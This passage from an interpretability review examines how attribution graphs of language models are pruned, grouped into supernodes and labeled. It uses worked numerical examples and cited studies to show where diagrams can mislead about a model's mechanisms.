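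To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count every deleted node as an error node. They did this at four thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default threshold, 30% of the weighted input to this graph comes from nodes that are either unexplained or missing. Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness very little. Per node, removing the 28 nodes that disappear between the last two rows lowers completeness about ten times as much as removing the 99 that disappear between the first two. But the score falls steadily without a sharp bend, so the choice between stopping at 0.80 and at 0.90 depends on how many nodes a person is willing to read.

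### Whether influence picks the right nodes

Both scores are computed from the graph alone. They measure how much influence pruning removes, but a node with little influence in the graph could still matter in the underlying model.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in the underlying model and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They did this with constrained patching, which holds MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers so that knock-on effects appear only after that range, and they tried several ranges. They then compared the size of each change with the feature's influence, its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Influence predicted the changes best, followed by the direct edge. This is a good reason to prune by influence rather than by either simpler measure, and it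 fits with the 0.72 correlation they found for effects between pairs of features.

The test removed one feature at a time, whereas pruning removes hundreds at once. Features with small separate effects can have a large effect together, either because the effects add up or because one feature matters only when another is active. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, looked for the second case in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They kept a fixed number of features per prompt and ranked the candidates by an estimate of each one's separate effect. They also paired candidates just below the cutoff with some of the chosen features, and moved a candidate up the list if a pair had a larger effect than the two separate effects would predict.

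On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, 50 features chosen this way reproduced the output about as well as 75 chosen only by their individual effects. The advantage had disappeared by 200 features. Interactions between weak features therefore matter most when a researcher keeps only a few dozen features, as in a readable diagram.

### How many nodes reproduce the output

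In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues kept only a small set of features and measured how far these restored the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, where 1 would be full restoration. In Gemma-2-2B, 50 features restored 0.34 of it on average, 100 restored 0.40, and 200 restored 0.55. Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.40 or more. In Llama-3.2-1B, 200 features restored 0.43. An attribution graph of this size may well include the most important features, but they would not produce the answer by themselves.

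Even in older, smaller models, a sparse circuit can depend on error nodes, which hold the part of the model's activity that the features leave unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuits in Pythia-70M, a tiny open model, that choose a verb form to match the subject of the sentence. About 100 sparse features explained most of the model's behavior on this task, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the 100 features were enough only with those nodes in place. The same limit applies to any attribution graph that uses error terms to match the model's output.

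Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, investigated how small a working part of a model can be. They did not use transcoders. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. In their graphs, an edge is one operation at one token position, such as an attention head copying from one word to another or an MLP layer adding its output to the residual stream. Starting from the final state of the last token, their algorithm repeatedly added the available edge that contributed most to its target, until the graph reached a chosen size. They then ran the model with every other edge switched off.

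About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40 to 60% of the probability. Recovering more of the probability took about ten times as many edges. For a 100-token prompt and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the full graph has about 5 million edges, so 0.1% is about 5,000 and 1% is about 50,000. A pruned attribution graph also has tens of thousands of edges, but the two kinds of edge aren't equivalent, because one MLP edge in this study stands for everything an MLP layer does at one position, which a transcoder would divide among many features.

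These results support the idea behind pruning, since a small part of the computation determines the model's top answer. They also suggest that the size of that part varies from prompt to prompt. Kervadec and colleagues found that the subgraph had to be larger when the model was less certain of the next token and when the word was rarer. Unlike a drawing that always has half a dozen boxes, a threshold on influence can accommodate this, because it keeps more nodes when influence spreads more widely.

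Tests that keep part of a model and replace the rest also have problems. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that ablating a pruned graph of 56 components, 0.12% of the model, changed the prediction in 95% of cases. When the test instead kept the pruned graph and replaced everything else, the prediction survived most often at a threshold of 0.7 and less often at 0.9, although the 0.9 graph contained everything in the 0.7 graph and more. The paper attributes this to the test rather than the particular model. Replacing most of a network puts the remainder in conditions that don't normally occur, so a low score doesn't prove that the wrong part was kept. Removing the pruned graph is less prone to this problem, but it shows only that the graph was needed for the prediction, not that it was enough.

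### Features that are weak on one prompt and strong on another

All these measurements concern the prompt the researcher traced. A diagram can score well on all of them and still lead to a wrong prediction about another prompt, as an invented example shows.

Suppose four features feed one logit, leaving aside the token nodes. On the traced prompt the features contribute +5, +3, −1 and +1, so their shares of the influence are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first two shares add up to exactly 0.8, the threshold, so the software deletes the other two features. A second prompt is the same except that the inhibiting feature, which contributed −1, is nine times as active.

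| Feature | Edge on traced prompt | Kept after pruning? | Edge on second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Q | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| R | −1 | No | −9 |
| S | +1 | No | +1 |
| Sum of all four | 8 | | 0 |
| Sum of P and Q | 8 | | 8 |

On the traced prompt, pruning seems harmless because both sums are 8. On the second prompt the four features cancel out, but someone working from the pruned diagram would still expect 8 and would see no reason in it to doubt that, since it omits R.

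The perfect match on the first prompt was partly luck, because the two deleted features happened to cancel. On the second prompt, the edges have sizes 9, 5, 3 and 1, so the software would keep R and P and delete Q. Without that cancellation, the kept edges add up to −4, while the true sum is 0.

Pruning depends only on the size of an edge, which is activation times weight. A feature can have a small edge because it has little to do with the output or because it was barely active on the traced prompt, and pruning removes it either way. This is harmless if the diagram is used to explain the model's output on that prompt. For predicting the model's behavior on other prompts, it is also worth keeping features that were barely active on the traced prompt but have large weights into the remaining nodes.

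A researcher could look for such features using the weights alone, since the part of a weight that runs along the residual stream is the same on every prompt, but the resulting list would be mostly noise. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident, a problem known as interference. Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens of text and found that many of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together.

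They therefore tried multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together. This made the strongest connections much easier to interpret, but it does not handle inhibition well. When one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so the measure gives little weight to the kind of connection that matters in the example. For now, the practical way to find a feature like R is to trace a prompt that activates it strongly, which requires guessing what that prompt might look like.

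Pruning can also delete a step that the researcher expects to find. In at least one case, the pruned graph lacked the intermediate step of a two-step question. This kind of loss is easier to notice because the researcher is looking for the missing step.

### What the researcher chooses to draw

A pruned graph with hundreds of nodes is still too large to print, so a researcher opens it in an interactive viewer, follows the paths that look important, and selects the nodes to draw. There is no threshold for this choice. Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and Ameisen and colleagues say they draw the parts they believe are most noteworthy.

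Strong paths can be missing from the drawing. In the graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II, a direct path runs from the token "B" in the prompt to the answer, and some features push the model to say "B". Ameisen and colleagues mention both in the text but leave them out of the discussion for simplicity, and no pruning rule would have removed them for that reason.

This kind of selection is also why they did not score their drawings. A drawing that left out necessary but "boring" features, such as those that mark a math problem, could score badly even if it got the interesting part right.

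A feature may be boring because it is active whenever a mechanism runs, in which case the mechanism could depend on it. Suppose a feature for "sum ending in 5" activates only when its input exceeds 5. On a written sum, it receives 4 from the digits and 2 from the math-problem feature, so its input is 6 and it activates. If the same digits appear in a list of house numbers, the math-problem feature is off, the input is only 4, and the "sum ending in 5" feature stays inactive. A diagram that shows only the digits explains the written sum correctly, but it also suggests that the model would add up the house numbers.

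The addition example in *Circuit Tracing* may involve a condition of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues included the prefix in the prompt "calc: 36+59=" because 18L does much better on the problem with it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need it. A diagram of how the two numbers combine would not show that 18L's mechanism works less well without the prefix.

Ameisen and colleagues have a reasonable defense for leaving out features that are equally active on every addition problem. Such features can't explain why the model answered 95 on one problem and 84 on another. Similarly, an investigator who reports that faulty wiring caused a fire doesn't mention the oxygen in the room. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could make the choice less subjective by tracing a family of similar prompts and leaving out the features that are active on all of them.

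The defense works for explaining why the model gave one answer and not another within the family, but not for predicting whether the mechanism will run on a prompt outside it, and predictions about new prompts are often of that kind. The result also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Features for the "calc:" format would look boring if every prompt began with "calc:", but would stand out if the set also included word problems. A diagram could keep its few boxes and still list the shared features it omits, so that readers would know when to expect the account to hold.

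The shared part of the computation may also be large. Kervadec and colleagues compared their subgraphs across thousands of unrelated passages and found that the smallest ones that recover the top token were built largely from the same components. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 20% of components that appeared most often accounted for 80% of all the edges in these subgraphs. A component here is a whole attention head or MLP layer, which can do different things on different passages, so this doesn't prove that the passages share features. But it suggests that the model's answer relies heavily on general computation that a drawing of one prompt's distinctive steps would leave out.

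### The scores of one hand-made diagram

Among the studies covered here, only Birardi and Paulo publish scores for a hand-made diagram. The diagram, which is public on Neuronpedia, covers the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. This model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and gives "Austin" a probability of only about 30%. The diagram's creator picked 21 features (the paper's appendix counts 22) and sorted them into five named supernodes. When every other feature is counted as an error node, the diagram has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

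The first number matches the pruned acronym graph above, but the second is much less favorable. About 70% of the influence on the output travels by routes that the diagram does not show. Part of that loss comes from the transcoder, because some paths would start at error nodes even if the diagram included every feature. Birardi and Paulo also automatically grouped a larger selection of 458 features on the same prompt, and that version has a replacement score of 0.53. Adding features can only raise this score, so the full graph must score at least 0.53. The transcoder's errors can therefore account for at most 0.47 of the missing 0.70, and drawing so few features accounts for at least 0.23. On this prompt, selection removed at least about 43% of what the graph could have explained.

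This is one diagram of one prompt, and other diagrams may do better or worse. The published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, so they are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues write that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, which is consistent with a low replacement score on a case chosen because it worked well.

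A person can choose features well and still get a low score. Birardi and Paulo tested the Dallas diagram by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the 49 other states. They suppressed features from the other state's graph and amplified features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 38 of the 49 states with the hand-picked features, and for 3 with the 21 most influential features in the Dallas graph. The hand-picked set had an advantage because the researchers could try different combinations of its groups and count the best, while they amplified the top 21 together. Still, the hand-picked features they amplified had, on average, only about a fifth as much influence as the top 21.

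Many of the most influential features apparently do general work. In another test, Birardi and Paulo amplified only the most influential features from a question about Facebook's founder, and the model produced generic question-answering text or garbled output, never the founder's name. It named Mark Zuckerberg only when they amplified all 67 features that their method had grouped for the question. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which features the output depends on, but a poor guide to which ones make the answer "Austin" rather than another capital. A researcher who passes over high-influence features to draw the Texas ones may be choosing well if the goal is to explain why the answer is "Austin", but the diagram will leave out much of what the answer depends on.

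## Grouping features into supernodes

The hand-made Gemma diagram of the Dallas prompt shows 21 features as five boxes, or supernodes. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the members of a box are features at particular token positions, so one feature can belong to one box at "Dallas" and to another, or to none, at the end of the prompt. Unlike pruning, grouping keeps every member in the diagram, but a reader can no longer see what each one did. The box is a fair summary only if its members act together, which is the "one unit" premise.

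### Why one concept takes several features

Researchers group features because many features in a graph seem to have nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues think single features are often only "partial contributors" to a component of the mechanism, and they suggest several reasons why a component might be spread over many features.

One reason to group features is that similar ones repeat across layers. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner, who observed this growth in GPT-2 and two other open model families, conjectured that it lets a layer drown out old information by writing new information at a larger size, which is simpler than deleting the old. The model would then have to keep amplifying anything it still needs at each layer. One CLT feature can cover all of these repeats, so CLT graphs should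 need less grouping of this kind than per-layer graphs do.

Another reason is feature splitting, in which general features tend to break up into specific ones when researchers train a larger dictionary (the full set of features). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature in a sparse autoencoder that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Ameisen and colleagues see splitting in their CLTs too. They found no single feature that fires whenever Claude 3.5 Haiku is about to say "during", and their features became less general as the CLT grew.

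When a dictionary splits math into several features, the model may have a single representation of math, which grouping the features recovers. Or the model may have several similar representations, and grouping the features hides the differences between them, as a smaller dictionary would have. The graph looks the same in both cases because it contains only the dictionary's features.

A related problem, feature absorption, leaves holes in general features. Ameisen and colleagues mention the kind of feature that responds to "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", because more specific features have taken over those two. The penalty that keeps their CLTs sparse shows why training would produce this:

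$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the size of its decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, each clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strongly it fires. A CLT might have one feature for words that start with D and another for the word "digital". If both fire on "digital", the penalty is about $2\lambda$. If the "digital" feature also writes the information about the D, the general feature doesn't need to fire, and the reconstruction is just as good with a penalty of only about $\lambda$. The general feature ends up responding to words that start with D, except for those common enough to have a feature of their own.

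Researchers cannot easily check a dictionary for such holes. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes a search for pairs of features that never fire together but have similar effects when removed, since absorption should produce this pattern. The author hoped that high-scoring pairs would also look like absorption to a person trying a few prompts, but so far they have not done so reliably.

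Absorption affects which features belong in a group. A general feature for U.S. cities might be active on a prompt about Chicago, while only a feature specific to New York would be active when the city is New York instead. An analyst could reasonably label a group in each graph "U.S. city", but the two groups might have no features in common.

In arithmetic, some concepts cannot be a single feature at all. Suppose a feature reads two numbers $x$ and $y$ directly. Its input before the threshold is then a sum of one term for each number and a constant, $h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$, and it follows that

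$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that reads the two numbers directly gets the same total input from 1+4 and 2+3 together as from 1+3 and 2+4 together. If it fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, its input is above the threshold for each, so its input must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Such a feature therefore can't fire on every pair that adds up to 5 and on no other pair.

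According to Ameisen and colleagues, this is why Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs contain an intermediate step of lookup-table features. One responds when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, another when they end in 7 and 8, and both feed features for a result ending in 5. A group for "the last digits add up to something ending in 5" would represent a real intermediate step that no single member could carry out. But the graph of 36+59 contains only the member for 6 and 9, because the others are inactive on that prompt. An analyst would need other prompts to assemble the whole group.

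### How researchers choose the members

Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever shared property matters for the claim they are making about the mechanism. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output words, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges. They also generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push each later node in the same direction.

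These criteria can conflict. For the acronym graph, *Circuit Tracing* shows the edges into a feature that promotes the completion "DAG". Four of these edges come from features whose labels all describe an N at the beginning of an acronym, and their weights are +0.012, +0.006, −0.009 and −0.013. Someone who groups by context would put all four features in one box, with a net effect of −0.004, and would probably conclude that the N hardly matters. Grouping by the direction of the effect would instead give two boxes, which contribute +0.018 and −0.022.

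Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping. They clustered features by their decoder vectors, which groups features with similar outputs, and by the edges of the graph. Neither method produced all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. This is not surprising if the criterion changes from box to box, because a clustering method with one fixed measure of similarity would have to capture every criterion. In the acronym diagram, for example, the features in the "Digital" box respond to the same word, while those in the "say DAG" box promote the same completion.

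Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that because people had always grouped features by hand, nobody had to define a good group precisely. Before automating the step, they propose three properties: the members of a group should have similar functions, no group should be so large that it dominates the analysis, and no group should mix members with opposite effects on the output. They included the last property because they often saw features that respond to the same input words but push the output in opposite directions.

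A feature's name can also determine which supernode it belongs to. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a supernode as a group of features with the same role and name. Under this definition, a wrong label puts a feature in the wrong supernode, so the "true label" and "one unit" premises both fail.

Ameisen and colleagues write that the coherence of their groups is worth evaluating, but they did not try to measure it and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. Readers can check whether a group's members resemble each other by opening the interactive graph and looking at the texts that activate each one. But two features can respond to very similar texts and still have different effects, as the four N features do.

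In 100 graphs of Dallas-style prompts, Patel and colleagues found that their automated method placed about 27 of the 45 transcoder features in each graph, or 60%, in a supernode. A diagram made only of supernodes would therefore leave out two in five features. When they used the model's own neurons instead, the method placed only 22%. They suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept.

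### The "Digital" group

The acronym graph has three features active on the word "Digital", and each responds to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

The merger discards the differences in case and context. This is harmless for the acronym, but the differences might matter if the next word depended on how the text uses "digital". For example, different features in the group might fire for a digital clock and a digital artery, which supplies blood to a finger. The model would then have information that distinguishes the two uses, but a box labeled "Digital" would not show it.

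Merging features also discards how much each one contributes. In the view of the "say DAG" feature's edges, three features from layer 1 are labeled "digital" and have edges of 0.032, 0.014 and 0.008. A fourth, for "digital" in compound nouns, contributes 0.005 from layer 9. The strongest of the three layer 1 features supplies about 60% of their total. If another prompt activated only the weakest one, at the same strength, the supernode would contribute about 15% of what it does here. Writing the organization's name in lowercase might change which members fire, since they differ by case.

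Members of a supernode should ideally promote each other, but these three features can't because they are all in the same layer.

The "Digital" box does little to help a reader predict what 18L does with "National Data Analytics Group", because the features in it would probably be inactive. The next box, for saying a D, is the useful one. If only the initial letter matters, features for "Data" should feed that box just as well. The reason for merging the features therefore applies to many more words than the label "Digital" does.

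### The "Michael Jordan" group

The members of a second published group are much less alike. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", 18L answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. In the diagram, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from a box for Michael Jordan to features about basketball. Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to supply the information about Jordan, and they put all of those mechanisms in that one box.

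One member, in layer 1, responds to the pair of words "Michael Jordan". The others also respond to other things:

| Members | Also active on | A prompt where the difference would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Features for "Michael" | Other people called Michael | "Michael Phelps plays the sport of" |
| Features for other celebrities | Those celebrities | A question about an actor's profession |
| A feature that prefers "synergy" | The word "synergy" | A company's press release |

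The last of these features is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. It is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include such features as long as they share some property relevant to the prompt.

On a prompt about the swimmer Michael Phelps, the "Michael" features would be active and some of the celebrity features might be. Someone who therefore treated the supernode as active would expect the answer "basketball". The model could still avoid that answer, because the feature for the pair "Michael Jordan" would be inactive. Prompts about the two men differ in which of the supernode's features are active, and the supernode doesn't show this.

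In the press release example, a reader could wrongly infer from the active "synergy" feature that the model is representing Michael Jordan. This mistake would be minor in practice, because a reader who checked the supernode's other features would find most of them inactive.

If the feature that responds most strongly to "synergy" really adds to the score of "basketball" on this prompt, leaving it out would understate what the model's information about Jordan contributes. Ambiguous features can also be precise in combination. *Circuit Tracing* describes another feature that responds to "rhythm", Michael Jordan and several other unrelated things. When the "synergy" and "rhythm" features are both active, the text is much more likely to be about Jordan than when only one is, because few other texts would activate both. The model could use this combination without having any feature that responds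 to Jordan alone.

### The edge between two groups

Once the boxes exist, the many edges between their members have to become one arrow. Ameisen and colleagues compute its strength from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ as

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} f_j \sum_{i \in S} A'_{ji}}{\sum_{j \in T} f_j}$$

The matrix $A'$ holds the edges between individual nodes, which can naturally be read as shares of the target's input. Ameisen and colleagues call the weight $f_j$ "frac_external", which suggests that it is the fraction of a target member's input from outside its own group. The formula therefore sums the edges from all the source members and takes a weighted average over the target members, giving little weight to members that get most of their input from the rest of their group.

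This weighting makes sense for groups that amplify a signal. For example, a group might contain ten Copenhagen features in successive layers, where the first gets 60% of its input from the source and each of the others gets all its input from earlier members. A plain average over the ten would give the arrow a strength of 0.06, even though the source drives the whole chain. The weighted average gives 0.6, because the nine later members have a weight of zero.

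The same weighting can make an arrow describe only part of a group. Take an invented group with the word "Jordan" itself and two features for the player, and let the source be the word "Michael". The token "Jordan" has no inputs, so it adds nothing to either sum. The first feature gets 0.9 of its input from outside the group, including 0.6 from the source. The second gets only 0.1 from outside, including 0.05 from the source. The arrow is then

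$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.05}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.545$$

The first feature accounts for 0.54 of this and the second for 0.005, so the arrow describes almost only the first.

The diagram does not show whether the arrow also describes the second feature fairly, because that depends on where the rest of the feature's input comes from. If it comes from the first feature, the source also affects the second feature indirectly, and its direct and indirect shares add up to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59, which is close to the arrow's weight. If it comes from the token "Jordan", the source supplies only 5% of the second feature's input, and the arrow is about ten times too strong for that feature.

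This matters most when the second feature is the one that promotes "basketball". The diagram would then show a strong arrow from "Michael" to the group and a strong arrow from the group to "basketball". A reader would join them into one route, even though the first arrow reflects input to one feature and the second reflects output from another. The formula does not account for which members affect later nodes.

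The arrows evidently keep their signs, since the basketball features in the Michael Jordan diagram have negative edges to the word "football". Pruning instead uses absolute values to calculate influence, so two strong edges of opposite sign survive it. They can still cancel when an analyst merges their sources, and the arrow between the boxes then disappears. The preference for grouping features that push in the same direction guards against this.

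An arrow also doesn't show how many features are in the groups it connects. In the acronym diagram, the group for saying an A in second position contains one feature, while the group for saying a D in first position contains six. Ameisen and colleagues give this difference in size as one reason they had to suppress some groups more strongly than others before the output changed.

### When a group behaves as one variable

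The members of a group can be similar in every way listed so far and still not act as a unit. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Geiger and colleagues, provides a more exact test through a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. The basic requirement is that intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model.

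For a supernode, the simple model replaces the activations of all the members, $m = (m_1, \dots, m_k)$, with a single value $\tau(m)$. This works only if any two settings of the members that give the group the same value also have the same effects on everything later:

$$\tau(m) = \tau(m') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{effect}_t(m) = \text{effect}_t(m') \quad \text{for every later node } t$$

If two settings with the same value had different effects, nobody could predict the effect from the value alone.

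The following grouping fails this test. Two features each add 2 to the input of a target feature, whose threshold is 3. On the traced prompt both are active, so the target receives 4 and fires. An analyst puts the two features in one box and draws an arrow to the target. On another prompt only one of the two is active. The target receives 2 and does not fire, but the analyst sees an active member and considers the box active.

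| | First feature adds | Second feature adds | Target receives | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced prompt | 2 | 2 | 4 | Active |
| Second prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 | Silent |
| Third prompt | 4 | 0 | 4 | Active |

The two members here have the same effect on the target, so the problem comes from treating the box as on whenever any member is active, rather than from combining features that differ. Under that rule, the group has the same value on the first two prompts, but its effect on the target differs. Treating the box as on only when all its members are active also fails. On the third prompt, one feature is twice as active as before and the other is off, so the box would count as off, but the target fires.

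Defining the group's value as the sum of what its members add does work. The sum is 4, 2 and 4 on the three prompts, and the target fires whenever it exceeds 3. The same group therefore passes or fails depending on how one defines its value. A published diagram usually shows only a named box, and readers will tend to think of the box as on or off.

With more than one target, even a weighted sum of the members' activations may not determine what every target receives. Suppose a group has two members with activations $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their weights are 2 and 1 into target A, and 4 and 2 into target B. Then $2m_1 + m_2$ determines both inputs. But suppose the weights into B are 1 and 2 instead. If only the first member is active, at strength 1, A receives 2 and B receives 1. If only the second is active, at strength 2, A receives 2 and B receives 4. No single weighted sum can predict both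 inputs. Leaving aside members that feed each other, a group in the local replacement model can be reduced to one number only if its members' weights are in the same proportion for every target.

The "Digital" features have positive edges to the same later nodes, which is weaker than this condition. Their edges to one "say DAG" feature are 0.032, 0.014 and 0.008. One could test the condition by dividing each edge by its source's activation to get the weight, then checking whether the weights into the other targets have similar proportions. The graph contains all the numbers needed.

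Few real groups would meet the condition exactly, but a claim about a particular output requires it only for the targets on the way to that output and for settings that actually occur. If the two features in the threshold example always fire together, at about the same relative strength, it is safe to treat them as on or off. Researchers can count how often one fires without the other by running the model on a large sample of text, without having to interpret the features. Grouping is riskier when members often fire separately, especially if the claim concerns new prompts.

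### Arguments for and against grouping

The threshold example is also a good argument for grouping. On the traced prompt, each feature adds 2 to a target that needs more than 3 to activate, so neither is enough alone. Saying that the two together activate the target is simpler than describing each one separately, and it describes the mechanism better. If a model spreads its knowledge of Texas over many features, a diagram of only the strongest one would describe that feature precisely, but the relevant unit would be the group.

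Groups may also depend less than single features on how the transcoder was trained. Retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random seed can give different features, and a larger dictionary splits them further. A second transcoder might likewise divide the model's knowledge of Texas into different features. A claim about a single feature of the first transcoder would then not carry over to the second, but a claim about a Texas group might. Training several transcoders and grouping each one's features separately would test this.

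The main objection is that researchers form the groups with an explanation already in mind. An analyst who traces the Dallas prompt knows that the answer is "Austin" and expects Texas to be involved. With hundreds of features to choose from, the analyst will very likely find some related to Texas. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, another LessWrong post, describes the usual workflow as grouping features intuitively and then refining the groups by trial and error. It cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours for one prompt. In each round of refinement, the analyst can move features that don't fit the expected explanation.

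The rule that admitted the "synergy" feature gives the analyst a lot of freedom. A feature may join a supernode if it shares a property relevant to the prompt, and the analyst decides what is relevant. Almost any feature active on "Michael Jordan" could therefore qualify.

Analysts choose the supernodes, but they cannot invent edges between them, because the software has already computed every number that goes into those edges. If the features an analyst calls "Texas" had no edges to anything that promotes "Austin", no grouping would create one. A grouping can also reasonably depend on the question. For example, merging the "Digital" features is right for a claim about first letters but would be wrong for a claim about the word's meaning.

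This answer doesn't cover errors that come from grouping features together, such as the route that enters the "Jordan" group at one member and leaves from another. All the edges behind those arrows are real, but the route appears only because the diagram puts both features in one box. Suppressing the whole group to see whether the output changes wouldn't reveal the error, because it affects both features at once.

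Analysts could guard against hindsight by fixing the grouping rule before they look at the paths to the output, or by having a second person form the groups from only the features and the texts that activate them. If both groupings lead to the same account of the mechanism, that account probably doesn't depend on the first analyst's expectations. Otherwise, the differences between the groupings would show which groups the account relies on.

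Another objection, which Ameisen and colleagues raise themselves when they discuss addition, is that groups hide steps. They could plot each feature over all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, which showed that features at different depths had different roles, from simple facts about the inputs to precise facts about the sum. They have no such plot for less structured areas. They think labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" probably combine many features with specialized roles and hide an intricate process. A diagram with one "harmful request" box could then correctly show that the model recognized the request as harmful without showing how.

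Ameisen and colleagues treat hand grouping as a laborious workaround that probably loses information. They would prefer a dictionary with both general and specific features, so that an analyst could choose a level of generality without building it by hand. They cite "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders and "meta-SAEs", which unify related features after training, as attempts at this. Training a smaller CLT would also give more general features but capture less of the model's computation.

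Such a dictionary would answer the objection about hindsight, because training would determine the groups before anyone traced a prompt. It would not guarantee that each group behaves as a single variable, and neither does a high interpretability score. Patel and colleagues report that their automatically made supernodes are as interpretable as those made by people. But if the two features in the threshold example both responded only to Texas, the group would be easy to interpret and the prediction about the second prompt would still be wrong.

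## Labeling features from the texts that activate them

Each feature usually has a label, such as "Texas" or "say a D", before an analyst sorts features into supernodes. A person or a language model writes the label after looking at texts that activate the feature and at how the feature affects the output. Readers of a diagram rarely look at those texts and instead use the label to judge when a box should be active. A wrong label therefore gives them wrong expectations about new prompts, even if the grouping and the arrows are sound.

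### How people and software write labels

To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues look at snippets of public text where it is active. Their viewer shows the snippets with the strongest activation, then weaker ones down to nearly zero. It highlights each token according to how active the feature is there, and it lists the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses through its direct effect on the logits. If the label is still unclear, the researchers look at which other features the feature connects to in the graph.

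Automated systems usually label features from less evidence. Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini five activating texts per feature, the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, and the prompt under study. They instructed the model to treat the activating texts as the main evidence, to use the promoted tokens only when they form a clear pattern, and to write a label of at most five words with a brief elaboration.

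A label based on five texts can easily omit part of what a feature does. Suppose a feature responds to two topics, and nine in ten of its activating texts are about the more common one. Five texts drawn at random would all be about that topic 59% of the time. With 40 texts, the chance falls to about 1.5%. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses 40, with four from each of ten levels of activation, so that the label also reflects texts on which the feature is only weakly active.

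Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. That was their impression in early 2025, and the evidence since then is indirect. The groups that Patel and colleagues made automatically scored as well as hand-made ones, but a language model assigned those scores and they rate whole groups, so the scores don't show whether a person or a model writes better labels for single features. Patel and colleagues note that people use more context, including the surrounding features in the graph, and that on arithmetic prompts their automated group labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

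### Input, output and abstract features

Some features respond to one word or to closely related words. Ameisen and colleagues call these input features and find them mostly in early layers. Input features, such as the "Digital" features in the acronym graph, are easy to label because the highlighted word is nearly the same in every snippet.

Output features, which are common in late layers, promote a particular word or a group of related words. Researchers label them with "say", as in "say DAG". The highlighted words may have little in common, but the list of promoted tokens usually makes the label clear. Patel and colleagues tell their labeling model to treat a feature as a likely output feature when the highlighted tokens are words such as "of" or "the" and the same kind of word keeps coming next. They also tell it to use "say" sparingly, because a "say" label is a stronger claim than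 a topic label.

Middle-layer features are often more abstract and are the hardest to label. Such a feature may be active on many different words, so the highlighted words alone may not show what it represents. The list of promoted tokens is also less informative, because it covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, and a middle-layer feature often acts through later features. The labeler has to find what the contexts have in common or infer the feature's role from its neighbors in the graph. If a neighbor's label is wrong, the error can spread to other labels.

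A diagram often depends most on features that match neither a word in the prompt nor the answer. In the Dallas example, the word "Dallas" and the answer "Austin" are visible without a diagram. The interesting claim is that the model represented Texas in between, and that claim rests on the labels of these features.

### The mislabeled addition feature

For most features, nobody can check a label against every possible input. Addition is an exception, because software can record a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues compared plots of these activations with labels they had written from the dataset snippets alone, and found many mistakes in the labels.

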